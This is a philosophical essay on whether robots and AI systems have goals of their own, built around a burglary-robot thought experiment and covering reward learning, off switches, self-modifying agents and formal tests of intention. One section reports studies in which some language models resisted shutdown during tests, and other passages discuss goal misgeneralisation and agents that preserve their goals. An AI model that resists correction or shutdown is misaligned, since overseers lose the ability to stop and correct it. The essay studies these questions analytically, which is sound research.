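R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward it has just received, Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a robot has learned that taking silver from an open drawer is worth 10, but still values opening the drawer at 0. If γ is 0.9, opening the drawer gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The robot raises its estimate for opening drawers, although opening one earned it nothing. Over many attempts, it learns to open drawers because of what this leads to.

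Butlin separates goals from functions. A setting inside a neural network can have a function if training preserved it for its effects, just as a heart has the function of pumping blood. A goal belongs to a whole system, and on Butlin's account a system has one only if it learns to act in ways that bring more reward over a series of steps. The goal is the system's own even if a designer chose the reward. Hakli and Mäkelä could agree and still deny that the system is autonomous.

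Butlin's account is less convincing when it denies agency to a machine that hasn't learned. If a programmer wrote the planning robot's map-reading and route-finding by hand, Butlin would not call it an agent, however well it planned. He would also exclude a robot that had learned only to copy a real agent's movements from a list of correct answers. He argues that if we looked only at what happens just before a system acts, we would struggle to distinguish AlexNet from the Atari player, since neither does much reasoning. That is a good reason to consider how a fast-reacting system learned its responses. But a hand-written planner represents the results of its actions and chooses between them. A robot that goes through the kitchen to get the silver has the silver as its goal, even if it never had to learn how to plan the route.

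### The robot that takes empty red boxes

Suppose a designer uses reinforcement learning to train a robot in a hundred mock houses. In every house, all the valuables are in red boxes and every red box contains something valuable. The robot's reward depends on the value of what it brings out, which a scanner at the door measures. The operator then sends the robot into a real house and tells it to bring back valuables. It passes a silver teapot on the sideboard, picks up two empty red boxes and carries them out.

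Nobody gave the robot the goal of collecting empty boxes. The designer wanted valuables, the scanner measured their value and the operator asked for them. We would have to see what the robot does in other situations to find out what it is trying to get.

A robot that takes red boxes may be after valuables and wrongly believe that the boxes contain some. If so, it should put a box down after finding it empty, and if it can recognise silver, it should go back for the teapot. Alternatively, it may be after the red boxes themselves, in which case it would keep a box it knew to be empty and go round by the kitchen to get another. Or it may have no aim at all and, like Alexander's robot, close its gripper on anything red, including a patch of red light on the wall.

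We can't tell from its success in training which of these is right, because all three would have earned the same reward in the mock houses. Dennett describes a similar problem with a vending machine built to accept American quarters. Suppose somebody moves it to Panama and uses it to collect a local coin of the same size and metal. Accepting an American quarter is now a mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed. What the machine is supposed to detect depends on what people are using it for, and Dennett thinks that no deeper fact settles the matter. The robot gives us more evidence than the vending machine, because it can look inside a box, change its route or put something down.

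The training explains why taking an empty box counts as a failure. The robot's habit of taking red boxes persisted because it earned rewards, and it earned rewards because the boxes had valuables in them. In Butlin's terms, bringing out valuables is arguably the function of the habit. But the habit's function can differ from the robot's current aim. Similarly, a miser may have learned to value money because of what it could buy, but now want the money itself and refuse to spend any.

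If the robot is seeking red boxes, that goal is its own, since nobody else has it. The designer can still be responsible for what happens. *The ethics of designing artificial agents* (Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, 2008) argues that a designer keeps strong moral responsibility even for an artificial agent that can learn. The operator can be responsible too, because he sent the robot in to steal, and Walkington was guilty of burglary even though the till was empty.

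A goal of collecting red boxes would guide what the robot does next, for example by sending it on a detour to the kitchen to get another one. A defender of the instrument view might compare the goal to a misprint, which nobody would call the printing press's own idea, but a misprint doesn't guide what the press does next.

If the training had gone as the designer hoped, the robot would have taken the teapot. The same process would have produced the same kind of guiding state, but one that matched what the designer wanted. It would be strange if the robot could have a goal of its own only when its training had gone wrong.

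## Whether being steered or switched off makes the robot a tool

A goal that came from a programmer can still be the robot's own, but people may also control the robot while it works. One argument for the instrument view, that anything its owner can switch off is only a tool, confuses being able to stop a robot with steering it. There are at least four kinds of control, and they differ greatly in how much they leave the robot to decide.

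| Kind of control | What the person settles | What is left to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Every movement | At most small details, such as keeping its balance |
| Giving orders | The goal, and perhaps some limits on how to pursue it | The means |
| Holding a veto | Which of the robot's proposals go ahead | What to propose |
| Holding an on/off switch | Whether the robot runs at all | Whatever it does while it is running |

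In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) describes a range of AI systems, from a tool that only proposes actions for a person to approve to a system that runs continuously unless somebody overrides it. Perez also notes that European Union law requires high-risk AI systems to have a "stop" button or something similar. If a stop button were enough to make a machine a tool, every machine that complied with this rule would be a tool.

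### The perfect android

The case for calling a robot a tool is strongest when somebody steers it. The philosopher Susan Wolf imagined an android that seems exactly like a person, but whose programmer supplies its choices and even its thoughts from moment to moment. She concluded that we should treat it as a mechanic treats a car, rather than feel gratitude or resentment towards it. A car that won't start may annoy us, but it would be absurd to punish it. Wolf thought the same attitude suited the android because it only carries out its programmer's plans.

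Berkich, in *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency*, objects that Wolf's android is a remotely operated vehicle, like those engineers use on the ocean floor, rather than a programmed machine in the ordinary sense. A programmer normally writes the instructions first, and the machine carries them out without him. Wolf's programmer would have to receive whatever the android saw and heard and send back a response at once. Berkich thinks resentment is appropriate after all, because the android's agency is its operator's, so anyone who shouts at the android is shouting at the operator.

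Wolf and Berkich disagree about resentment, but on either view the android adds nothing of its own. The steered robot doesn't either. When its arm closes on the necklace, the operator has taken the necklace, much as the man in the corridor took the bag with his bamboo pole. A robot that adjusts its own grip to avoid dropping things is a better tool, but the operator still decides what it takes.

Wolf allows that her android might choose its actions because its programmer makes it choose them. That would make the android more like a person whose goals someone has manipulated, whereas the steered robot's operator sends it only movement commands.

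None of this applies to the planning robot. Its operator doesn't know that the dining-room door is locked, so the detour through the kitchen can't come from him. Berkich also considers an android that someone programs in the usual way and then leaves alone. He argues that if it behaved exactly like a person, we would have the same reasons to hold it responsible as we have for each other. If we could tell it apart from a person, the mechanic's attitude might be right. We can clearly tell the planning robot apart from a person, so perhaps nobody should resent it. But a fox that takes a chicken is still an agent, even though it makes little sense to resent it.

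In another of Berkich's examples, nobody steers the machine. Ted, a paranoid survivalist, sets a trap that shoots anyone who opens his door. He later replaces it with an armed robot that recognises his friends' faces and learns new ones by watching whom he talks to. The robot kills a substitute postman it has never seen. If the authorities put anyone in a secure hospital, it should be Ted, whichever device he used. Berkich sets out an argument that a machine's agency therefore only ever derives from its designer's. The example does show whom to hold responsible. But Ted's purposes explain less of the robot's behaviour than of the trap's, because the trap would have shot his friends too, whereas the robot recognised them and let them pass.

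### Orders and vetoes

Whether a robot that takes orders is an agent depends on how much the orders leave open. An order settles less than steering does. A robot told to "bring back valuables" still has to choose the room, the route and the object, and an employee who takes orders all day is still an agent. But if an operator listed every turn of the wheels in advance, the planning robot would have nothing left to decide and would become a scripted one.

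An operator with a veto responds to what the robot suggests. Suppose the robot has to send him a picture of each object and wait for his approval before taking it. If he approves the necklace, that explains why the robot went ahead, but not why it sent him a picture of the necklace instead of the clock. Similarly, a bank clerk whose manager must sign every loan still chooses which applications to recommend. The veto does tie the operator more closely to the crime, since he has agreed to this particular theft and not just to theft in general.

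### A switch that nobody presses

We can infer even less about how the robot behaves from the fact that it can be switched off. People can be controlled in similar ways. A doctor can sedate a patient, and a prison officer can lock a man in a cell. The patient does nothing intentionally while he is unconscious. But if he stole a watch from the next bed an hour earlier, the theft was still his, even though a nurse could have sedated him first.

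A thought experiment from Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) helps explain why. The paper attacks the principle that a person is responsible for an action only if he could have done otherwise. In the example, Black wants Jones to do something but would rather not reveal his involvement. He waits until Jones is about to decide, and he can tell which way Jones is leaning, perhaps from a telltale twitch in Jones's face. If Jones is about to make the wrong choice, Black will step in with a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain. But Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, and Black never intervenes. Frankfurt argues that Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black, because Black's power played no part in leading him to act.

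Frankfurt contrasts this Jones with another, who had also decided to do the thing but then received a threat so terrifying that he forgot his decision and acted from fear alone. The threat explains what the second Jones did. A burglar who sits at home with his finger on the off switch and never presses it is like Black. Without the switch, the robot would still find the door locked, go round by the kitchen and pick up the necklace.

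Philosophers still dispute whether Frankfurt refuted the principle. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* discusses the objection that Jones still has a small alternative, because he could have given the sign that would make Black intervene. Alvarez, in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the 'Principle of Alternate Possibilities'*, argues that the example is incoherent, since nothing could cause a person to perform an action he cannot avoid performing. Neither objection rescues the argument about the switch. An off switch can only stop the robot, so it doesn't have to cause any unavoidable action. The point about the necklace concerns what explains the theft, regardless of who is to blame for it.

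An unused switch can sometimes affect what a robot does. If the robot expects its operator to turn it off for making a noise, it may keep away from the piano. The switch then influences the robot through its own expectation of what the operator would do, which is a reason to call the robot an agent. The operator may also be to blame for not pressing the switch, but that failure doesn't explain why the robot committed the burglary, just as a lifeguard's failure to prevent a drowning doesn't explain why the swimmer went into the water.

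### Why the robot is running at all

The best reply for the instrument view is that the operator used the switch to turn the robot on. A prisoner had plans before anyone locked him up, and he will probably have others when he gets out. The robot, by contrast, sits in a cupboard until its operator wants silver stolen, and it goes back there after the job. So the operator decides when it is active and for what purpose.

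Frankfurt's example doesn't answer this, because Black never used his power and the operator has. The reply shows only that the robot is an instrument in the wide sense that also covers the dupe in the garage, not that it is a mere tool. A gang might keep a translator sedated and wake her only when it has a letter to translate. The gang would decide when she is active and for what purpose, but she would still choose the words.

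The robot, not the operator, picked the necklace over the clock, and that remains true even if the robot wants nothing once the job is done. A defender of the instrument view could point out that the translator, by contrast, wants many things unrelated to the gang, such as going home. This difference makes the robot much less independent than she is, and it may mean that nobody wrongs the robot by keeping it in a cupboard.

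### Why a robot might welcome a switch

Another version of the argument about the switch is that anything with aims of its own would resist being turned off, so a robot that accepts the switch has none. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that accepts the switch because of its aim. Its aim is to do what is best for its user, but it is unsure what that is. It can act without consulting the user, switch itself off, or propose its plan and wait for the user to either allow it or switch the robot off.

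Suppose the planning robot is deciding whether to take a painting. It estimates a probability of 0.6 that taking the painting would be worth +10 to its operator, and a probability of 0.4 that the painting is too famous to sell and would bring him only trouble, worth −20. The operator knows about paintings and will stop the robot if this is a bad one to take.

| Option | Good plan (0.6) | Bad plan (0.4) | Expected value |
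|---|---|---|---|
| Take the painting at once | +10 | −20 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the operator decide | +10 | 0 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

The robot does best by letting him decide, because he will switch it off only when its plan would have hurt him. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version of this. If *U* is the value of the plan to a user who chooses rationally, asking beats the robot's next best option by the smaller of two amounts:

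Pr(*U* > 0) × (average gain when *U* > 0) and Pr(*U* < 0) × (average loss when *U* < 0)

Here these are 6 and 8, so asking is better by 6. Asking has an advantage whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either well or badly.

A robot may prefer to ask even if acting at once looks worthwhile. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) repeats an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, in which an AI assistant is considering booking Alice an expensive hotel. The booking's value to her could be anything from −40 to +60, all equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. Asking is worth 18, because Alice will say yes with probability 0.6, and the hotel is then worth 30 to her on average.

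So a system can have aims and still accept an off switch. Researchers are trying to build such systems. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the shutdown problem as designing agents that people can safely turn off, that neither block nor force their own shutdown, and that otherwise pursue their objectives effectively. The game doesn't prove that any robot has aims in the full sense. Searle could agree with all the arithmetic and still call the robot's wish to please its user a figure of speech.

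The result also depends on the strong assumptions that the robot cares about what its user wants, that it is unsure what that is, and that the user chooses well. A robot that wanted batteries for itself would not have this reason to ask its user. As an example of a user who might choose badly, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that even with a perfectly rational user, a machine may avoid being switched off if the two have different information. A burglar at home who hasn't seen what his robot has seen could be in that position.

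Neth adds that the robot must value learning and must understand the answer. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may prefer not to ask, because the answer could mislead it. In another version of the hotel example, the assistant is already 90 per cent sure that Alice will like the hotel. Booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Asking would be the worse choice if the assistant misheard her yes or no just over 1 per cent of the time.

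### What resistance shows

Resistance to being switched off doesn't prove intention either, because a machine can keep going without intending to. Perez notes that a train resists stopping only through its momentum. The scripted robot might ignore a stop signal because nobody had written a response to one. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) found in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* that some AI models sometimes resisted shutdown in tests, even when told to allow it. But *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cautions that a language model's preference for continuing over stopping in a test does not demonstrate a motive or intention of self-preservation.

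Even if a system resists shutdown in pursuit of a goal, that goal need not be survival. A robot can't steal silver while it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it is otherwise indifferent to its own existence. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* attributes one model's resistance to a misguided attempt to finish its task, and reports that the resistance stopped once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority. If the burglary robot blocks the switch before it has delivered the silver but lets its operator turn it off afterwards, it was probably staying on to finish the theft.

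## Whether rewriting its own program makes the robot an agent

If a robot can rewrite its own program, its designer may not know what the program contains, and the robot may do things that nobody planned. Ada Lovelace doubted that a machine could do this. In her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, she wrote that it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform" and could not originate anything.

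Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, argued that a machine could learn. Engineers might write a program for a child's mind, which would be simpler than one for an adult's, and then educate it. He acknowledged that this sounds paradoxical, because a machine's rules should already determine how it responds to anything that happens to it, including its lessons. He resolved the paradox by distinguishing the rules that change during learning from the more fundamental rules that govern the learning. For example, a burglary robot might switch from searching sideboards first to searching bedrooms first, while keeping its rule of favouring places where it has found silver before.

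The engineers didn't order everything the robot does, though someone who agrees with Lovelace could say they did, since they wrote the rule that never changes. Ordering the robot to learn where people keep silver isn't telling it to look in the bedroom, just as ordering it to bring back valuables isn't telling it to take the necklace. Its next action also depends on the houses it has searched, which the engineers may never have seen.

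### Four ways to outrun a programmer

According to Berkich, Baker, in arguing that nobody could program a first-person perspective, treats every machine like the wind-up car with the notched disk. Berkich then imagines how the car could do more than its programmer specified.

| What the machine does | How the toy car would do it |
|---|---|
| Senses its surroundings | It has an echo-locator, and its disk cuts new notches in itself to steer around obstacles |
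| Learns | It has a destination and adjusts the notches according to whether it is getting closer |
| Evolves its program | It starts with several disks, throws out those that leave it stuck and uses the others as patterns for new ones |
| Writes programs | Its disk makes further disks, which can include information about obstacles and paths |

Berkich says that, in a real sense, the programs produced in the last two ways have no programmer. Nobody wrote them, but somebody decided that a disk is bad if it leaves the car stuck. His examples show that a machine can get information from sources other than its programmer, which is what he needs to answer Baker, but they don't show that its aim comes from another source. A machine also doesn't have to change its program to get information its programmer didn't supply, since the planning robot can discover a locked door while running the program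 it started with.

All four cars would sometimes surprise their makers. Turing wrote that machines often surprised him, and he expected critics to reply that this was no credit to the machines. Whether a machine deserves credit depends on why it was surprising. If the robot surprises its designer by going to the bedroom, it may have learned something about where people keep silver. Once the designer knows this too, he can predict where the robot will go next. Dice are also unpredictable, but they haven't learned anything that would help him predict how they will land.

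Predictability can even count in favour of agency. The neighbour could predict the detour through the kitchen because the robot was after the silver. A robot that turned left or right at random would be harder to predict but would have a weaker claim to be an agent.

### Changing methods and changing goals

A burglary robot that rewrites its route-finding program after getting stuck in a hallway has changed its methods, but its goal is still to steal silver. Its goal would change if it began collecting clocks for their own sake instead. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-improving computer program from 2025, could change only its methods.

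*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that started with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent analysed the logs from its own tests, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code, creating a new version. The system tested the new version on programming problems and added it to the archive if it could still edit code.

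One run of 80 rounds took about two weeks and raised the share of problems solved on SWE-bench, a test of making changes to existing software, from 20 to 50 per cent. A run on another test, Polyglot, raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had learned, for example, to edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best. The improved agents were also better at making improvements, since the gains soon tapered off when the researchers had the original agent make all the changes.

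But each agent produced a modified version of itself and the old version stayed in the archive, which is more like breeding than a person changing his ways. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes *Live-SWE-Agent*, which is closer to a robot that improves itself during a burglary because it changes its own tools while it works.

The Darwin Gödel Machine also relied on a fixed procedure for deciding what an agent should improve next. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this procedure editable in *Hyperagents*. A separate program for improving the procedure would itself have needed another program to improve it, so they combined the part that does the tasks and the part that makes improvements into one program that could edit both parts of itself.

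They then tested whether skill at making improvements carried over to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Improvers developed on other tasks produced graders with a median accuracy of 0.63 within 50 rounds, while the original improver's median was still 0. These medians exaggerate the difference in grading skill, because the original agent scored 0 for not giving its answers in the required format.

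| Part of the system | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and working methods | Editable | Editable |
| Procedure for deciding what to improve | Fixed | Editable |
| Rule for choosing which versions to develop | Fixed | Fixed in the main experiments |
| Tests that define success | Fixed | Fixed |
| Underlying language model | Fixed | Fixed |

Neither system could change what counted as success, so a burglary robot built the same way might get much better at stealing but couldn't decide to stop.

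### Why a robot might keep its goal

Even a robot that could change its goal might have a good reason not to. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, model an agent that chooses at every step both what to do in the world and which goal or rules for acting it will have next. They don't count ordinary learning as self-modification, because a system that learns by trial and error can follow the same overall rule throughout. Turing made a similar point about the rules that govern learning.

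One of their agents judges a possible future by adding up

u₁(first step) + γu₁(second step) + γ²u₁(third step) + …

where u₁ is the score that its present goal gives to what has happened by each step, and γ again makes later scores count for less. It also predicts how a change of goal would affect its behaviour. Everitt and colleagues prove that if this agent chooses perfectly, it will make only changes that leave its later actions just as good by its original goal. It might make its calculations faster, for example, but it would not adopt a goal that led it to act differently and do worse.

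Suppose a robot scores one point for each stolen item and expects to steal eight if it keeps this goal. It could instead adopt a goal that gives every situation a score of 100, and would then have no reason to steal. If we ignore the discount factor γ, three kinds of robot would judge this change differently.

| Kind of robot | How it judges the future | Keep the goal | Change the goal | What it does |
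|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | By its present goal, predicting its later behaviour correctly | 8 | 0 | Keeps the goal |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, without realising that its behaviour would change | 8 | 8 | Either |
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have at the time | 8 | 100 | Changes the goal |

The realistic robot would judge a change to its goals by the goals it has now, just as a mother might refuse a pill that would make her stop loving her children, even if she might be content after taking it. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing agent that finds a bug that lets it change its goal. A hedonistic agent would choose a goal that gave it the highest score whatever it did, and would then stop trying to win at chess. A realistic agent would keep its goal, because changing it would make the agent worse at winning.

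*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already argued that an agent will not choose to change its goal, but it assumed that the agent would modify itself only for a definite gain. Everitt and colleagues dropped that assumption but still assumed that an agent's changes to itself do not affect how the world responds. This would be false if a rival gang could read the robot's program and promised to bring its operator ten stolen items once the robot no longer wanted any. If those items count toward the robot's present goal, it would score ten by changing its goal and only eight by keeping it.

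Without an offer like that, the robot with the most settled goal may never use its power to change that goal. Another robot may change its goal by accident or because the new one is easier to satisfy. If changing goals were the mark of agency, the second robot would be more of an agent than the first, which seems wrong.

### Wanting to have different desires

In 1971 Frankfurt gave a reason to think that power over one's own goals might still matter. He argued that people, apparently unlike other animals, have second-order desires, which are desires to have or not to have certain desires. In an example retold in *Frankfurt's Theory*, from Texas A&M University - Corpus Christi, a psychologist who treats drug addicts wants to know what a craving feels like, but she doesn't want the craving to make her take drugs. An addict who hates his addiction wants his desire to stay clean to be the one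 he acts on. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition and thinks every person has some. He uses the word "wanton" for a creature that has none, such as an addict who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

If a robot didn't want to be a thief and rewrote its goal for that reason, it would have brought its desires into line with what it wanted them to be. According to notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt thinks people exercise freedom of the will by bringing their desires into line in this way. This is the best argument that self-modification could make a machine more like a person.

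In Frankfurt's sense, an addict who hates his addiction is a person even if he can't get rid of his craving, because he cares which desire moves him. The realistic robot can rewrite its goal, and in a way it cares which goal it will have, but only because of the eight items. It never evaluates whether stolen goods are worth wanting, so it is closer to a wanton who plans ahead. A wanton can reason about how to get what he wants, so he can be an agent without being a person.

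Gary Watson objected that Frankfurt hadn't explained why second-order desires should count as a person's own any more than other desires do. The same question applies to third-order desires, and Watson thought it arbitrary to stop the series by appealing to a "decisive commitment". Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, reports that Frankfurt later conceded that his account of this commitment was "terribly obscure". The same difficulty arises if a designer gives a robot a program that approves or rejects its goals, because the designer would have chosen that program's standards too.

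### The first revision

Galen Strawson sets out his Basic Argument in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*. As *Moral Responsibility and Foundationalism* summarises it, you do what you do because of the way you are, so to be responsible for what you do, you must be responsible for the way you are. That would require you to have created yourself, which is impossible. If you chose your present character, you must have chosen it on the basis of earlier preferences and standards, and you would have to be responsible for those too.

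Suppose a robot deletes its desire for silver because it judges that stealing hurts people. It may have adopted the standard behind this judgement in an earlier revision, on the basis of another standard. But the standard behind its first revision can't have come from an earlier one. It must have come from the robot's designer, its training or some accident, so the robot didn't choose it, however much of its program it has rewritten since.

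Humans don't choose where they start either. A child who decides to be honest must already care about something, such as his mother's approval. Strawson applies his argument to everyone. In The Believer's *An Interview with Galen Strawson*, he says that the impossibility of ultimate moral responsibility can be proved "with complete certainty", although he can't really live with this from day to day. If he is right, according to a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, punishing people for their actions is ultimately no more just than punishing them for the colour of their hair. Strawson allows that people are responsible in a weaker, everyday sense, and his argument gives no reason why a robot couldn't be responsible in that sense too.

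In *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Hartman rejects Strawson's claim that responsibility requires self-creation. He thinks our ordinary ideas about responsibility partly support this requirement and partly contradict it. For example, a reader can pity the Artful Dodger for being raised by Fagin and still blame him for taking the handkerchief. If Hartman is right, a robot can't escape blame just because it didn't choose its first standards. If Strawson is right, nobody is ultimately responsible, human or robot. Someone who wants to blame people but not robots needs to find another difference between them, such as a robot's inability to recognise a theft as its own act.

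The mercenary who became a peace activist didn't need to choose his first values in order to reject some of them later. He might have come to hate fighting because he pitied the wounded, even if he had never chosen to feel pity. A robot that wanted only silver, by contrast, would have nothing else to judge that desire by. If it also wanted to avoid distressing people, it could notice that the two desires conflict and weaken one of them. So being able to rewrite its goal does little to make a robot responsible if that goal is the only thing it cares about.

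### Agency without rewriting, and blame without new desires

A robot doesn't have to modify itself to be an agent. The planning robot would still detour through the kitchen to get the silver even if its program could never be changed. Self-modification isn't enough for agency either, since a program that overwrote parts of itself at random would change without aiming at anything, but self-modification can be evidence of agency. If a robot rewrites its route-finding program only when it fails to reach the silver, the rewriting is another thing it does to get the silver, like the detour.

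Changing one's methods matters very little for responsibility. A burglar who gets better at finding his way around dark houses doesn't become more responsible for his burglaries. He also doesn't have to be able to change his desires to be responsible. A man who will never stop wanting other people's watches can still refrain from stealing them, and people blame him if he doesn't.

A robot that changes its own goal isn't necessarily responsible for its actions, because it could make the change by accident or to make the goal easier to satisfy. The reason for the change is more informative. Suppose the robot learns that a silver teapot it stole belonged to the householder's late mother, returns it, and rewrites its program so that it won't steal again. That would be some evidence that it could judge its own conduct, which Gless, Silverman and Weigend thought robots could not do. The evidence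 would be stronger if nobody had trained the robot to return things.

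## How intention could be tested for, and what recent AI break-ins show

Much of the evidence about a robot's aims concerns what it would do if, say, the silver were upstairs or a red box turned out to be empty. Computer scientists have turned such questions into formal tests of intention and agency. There are now real cases to apply them to, because in 2026 AI systems that two companies were testing broke into computers nobody had meant them to enter.

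### If the silver would arrive anyway

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define an intention by the reason for a choice. An agent intended an outcome if another action it could have chosen would have been just as good for it, had that action been certain to bring about the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants with the intention of making them grow if she would be no worse off not watering them, were they certain to grow anyway.

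The definition separates aims from side effects. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. But he would still want to start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

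It also covers means. Ward and colleagues describe a coffee-fetching robot that has to get the beans, work the espresso machine and avoid being switched off before it finishes. It intends each of these, because it could skip any that were certain to happen without its help. The planning robot's burglary is similar.

| Outcome | What we suppose | Effect on the robot's reasons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
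| The operator gets the silver | The silver would reach him even if the robot stayed at home | Staying at home is just as good | Intended |
| The kitchen door opens | The door would open without the robot touching it | Leaving out that step is just as good | Intended as a means |
| The owner wakes up | The owner would wake even if the robot stayed at home | Staying at home still brings no silver | Side effect |
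| The owner loses the silver | The owner would lose it anyway, but the operator would not get it | Staying at home still brings no silver | Side effect |

The result for the door depends on which alternatives we consider. If the robot's only other option were to stay at home, a door that opened by itself would not make that option any better. We have to compare the burglary with the same burglary without one step. Ward and colleagues allow for this by comparing the agent's action with a chosen set of alternatives.

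Ward and colleagues' definition works less well for the owner's loss. Theft requires an intention to deprive the owner permanently, but most human burglars want the goods and don't care whether the owner is left without them. The definition treats the loss as a side effect for them too, so a court that used it alone would acquit most burglars. Ward and colleagues deliberately cover only direct intent, and a court would also need something like Ashton's category of oblique intent, which includes side effects that are almost certain.

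Some choices have several reasons. Suppose the trip uses so much battery power that the robot would not go for the silver alone or the necklace alone, but would go for both. If the robot were guaranteed the silver either way, staying at home would still not be as good as going, because it would lose the necklace. Ward and colleagues therefore allow an agent to intend a set of outcomes together, as long as nothing in the set is superfluous, which rules out adding the owner's waking up.

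Their formal version covers only outcomes the agent actually brings about in particular circumstances. Walkington found the till empty, so he did not intentionally cause anyone to lose money. But he would have done so if the till had held money, as he hoped when he went behind the counter, and that is enough for burglary.

### Trying the test on real systems

An AI system's beliefs and values are hard to examine directly, so Ward and colleagues also give a version of the definition that relies only on behaviour. The experimenter guarantees an outcome in advance and sees whether the system changes what it does. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the system always makes the best choice, even when its surroundings change, and switches only when it gains from switching. Real systems meet these conditions only roughly.

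One example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to collect a coin. Researchers trained one system on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the character, the system still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin could not have been its whole reason for going there. Another system, trained on levels with coins in many places, did not head for the end when the coin was in front of it, which suggests that it was trying to get the coin.

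The same experiment would work on the robot that takes empty red boxes. Someone could hand it the silver teapot before it entered the house. If it still went inside and took the boxes, it was not after valuables, or at least not only valuables.

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but not when the user mentioned an apple. By this test, it intended the user to say "banana" and not just to name a fruit. When they added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it began by steering the conversation towards monkeys.

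Another trial shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had been translating to teach him, since it stopped once he had the knowledge. A likelier explanation is that the extra sentence made the text's purpose more obvious. When experimenters secure an outcome, they may also give the system new information, so they have to check which of the two changed its behaviour.

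### Agent or device

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) tests for agency rather than for a particular intention. It turns Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation by comparing two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour. A "device" explanation is a rule for how the system responds to each input. An "agent" explanation consists of a goal and the assumption that the system usually takes the best available step towards it.

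Newton's laws explain a falling stone better than saying it wants to reach the ground, which doesn't explain why it follows a curve. For a thermostat, explanations based on its mechanism and on a goal are about equally simple. AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at the board game go, contains a network that can play well by responding to each position without searching ahead. Describing the network's mechanism would take a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a great deal.

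To decide between the explanations, Orseau and colleagues use Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after some evidence has come in:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) × P(agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) × P(agent) + P(behaviour | device) × P(device)]

Suppose we watch the planning robot meet the locked door, go round by the kitchen and reach the silver. Before watching, we think it equally likely to be an agent or a device. Suppose also that agents of the kinds we are considering would take this route with probability 0.2, and devices with probability 0.01. (These figures are only for illustration.) Then

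P(agent | behaviour) = (0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) = 0.1 ÷ 0.105 ≈ 0.95

The result depends on the starting estimate. Someone who first gave the robot only a 1 per cent chance of being an agent would raise that to about 17 per cent after one detour. A detour in a second house, if it were equally strong and independent evidence, would raise it to about 80 per cent.

The two likelihoods are averages over many possible explanations. In their experiments, Orseau and colleagues used a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Treated as a device, the triangle responds only to what is directly in front of it and to its own last move. That gives 24 possible situations with four possible moves in each, which allows about 280 trillion different rules. Some rule will fit almost any path, but each rule starts with a very low probability. Treated as an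 agent, the triangle has four possible goals, one for each balloon. Some paths were better explained by a device and others by an agent. A triangle that occasionally changed its goal could still count as an agent.

The result therefore depends on which explanations are on the list. If we left out the rule "go towards the nearest shiny object", a simple device that followed this rule might look like an agent. The result also depends on what we count as an input. If we include the operator's radio signals, the very short rule "follow the signals" fully explains the steered robot's purposeful-looking path through the house.

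The calculation also would not distinguish a robot that settles on a plan, as Bratman's account of intention requires, from one that keeps recalculating but takes the same path.

### How hard a system tries

Other researchers measure goal-directedness by degree. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox, Belardinelli and Everitt, 2024) scores a system by how much better we can predict its choices if we assume that it pursues a certain goal than if we assume that it chooses at random. A robot that goes for silver in every house would score highly for the goal of getting silver. The scripted robot might score well in the one house its script was written for, but it would score badly if somebody moved the sideboard.

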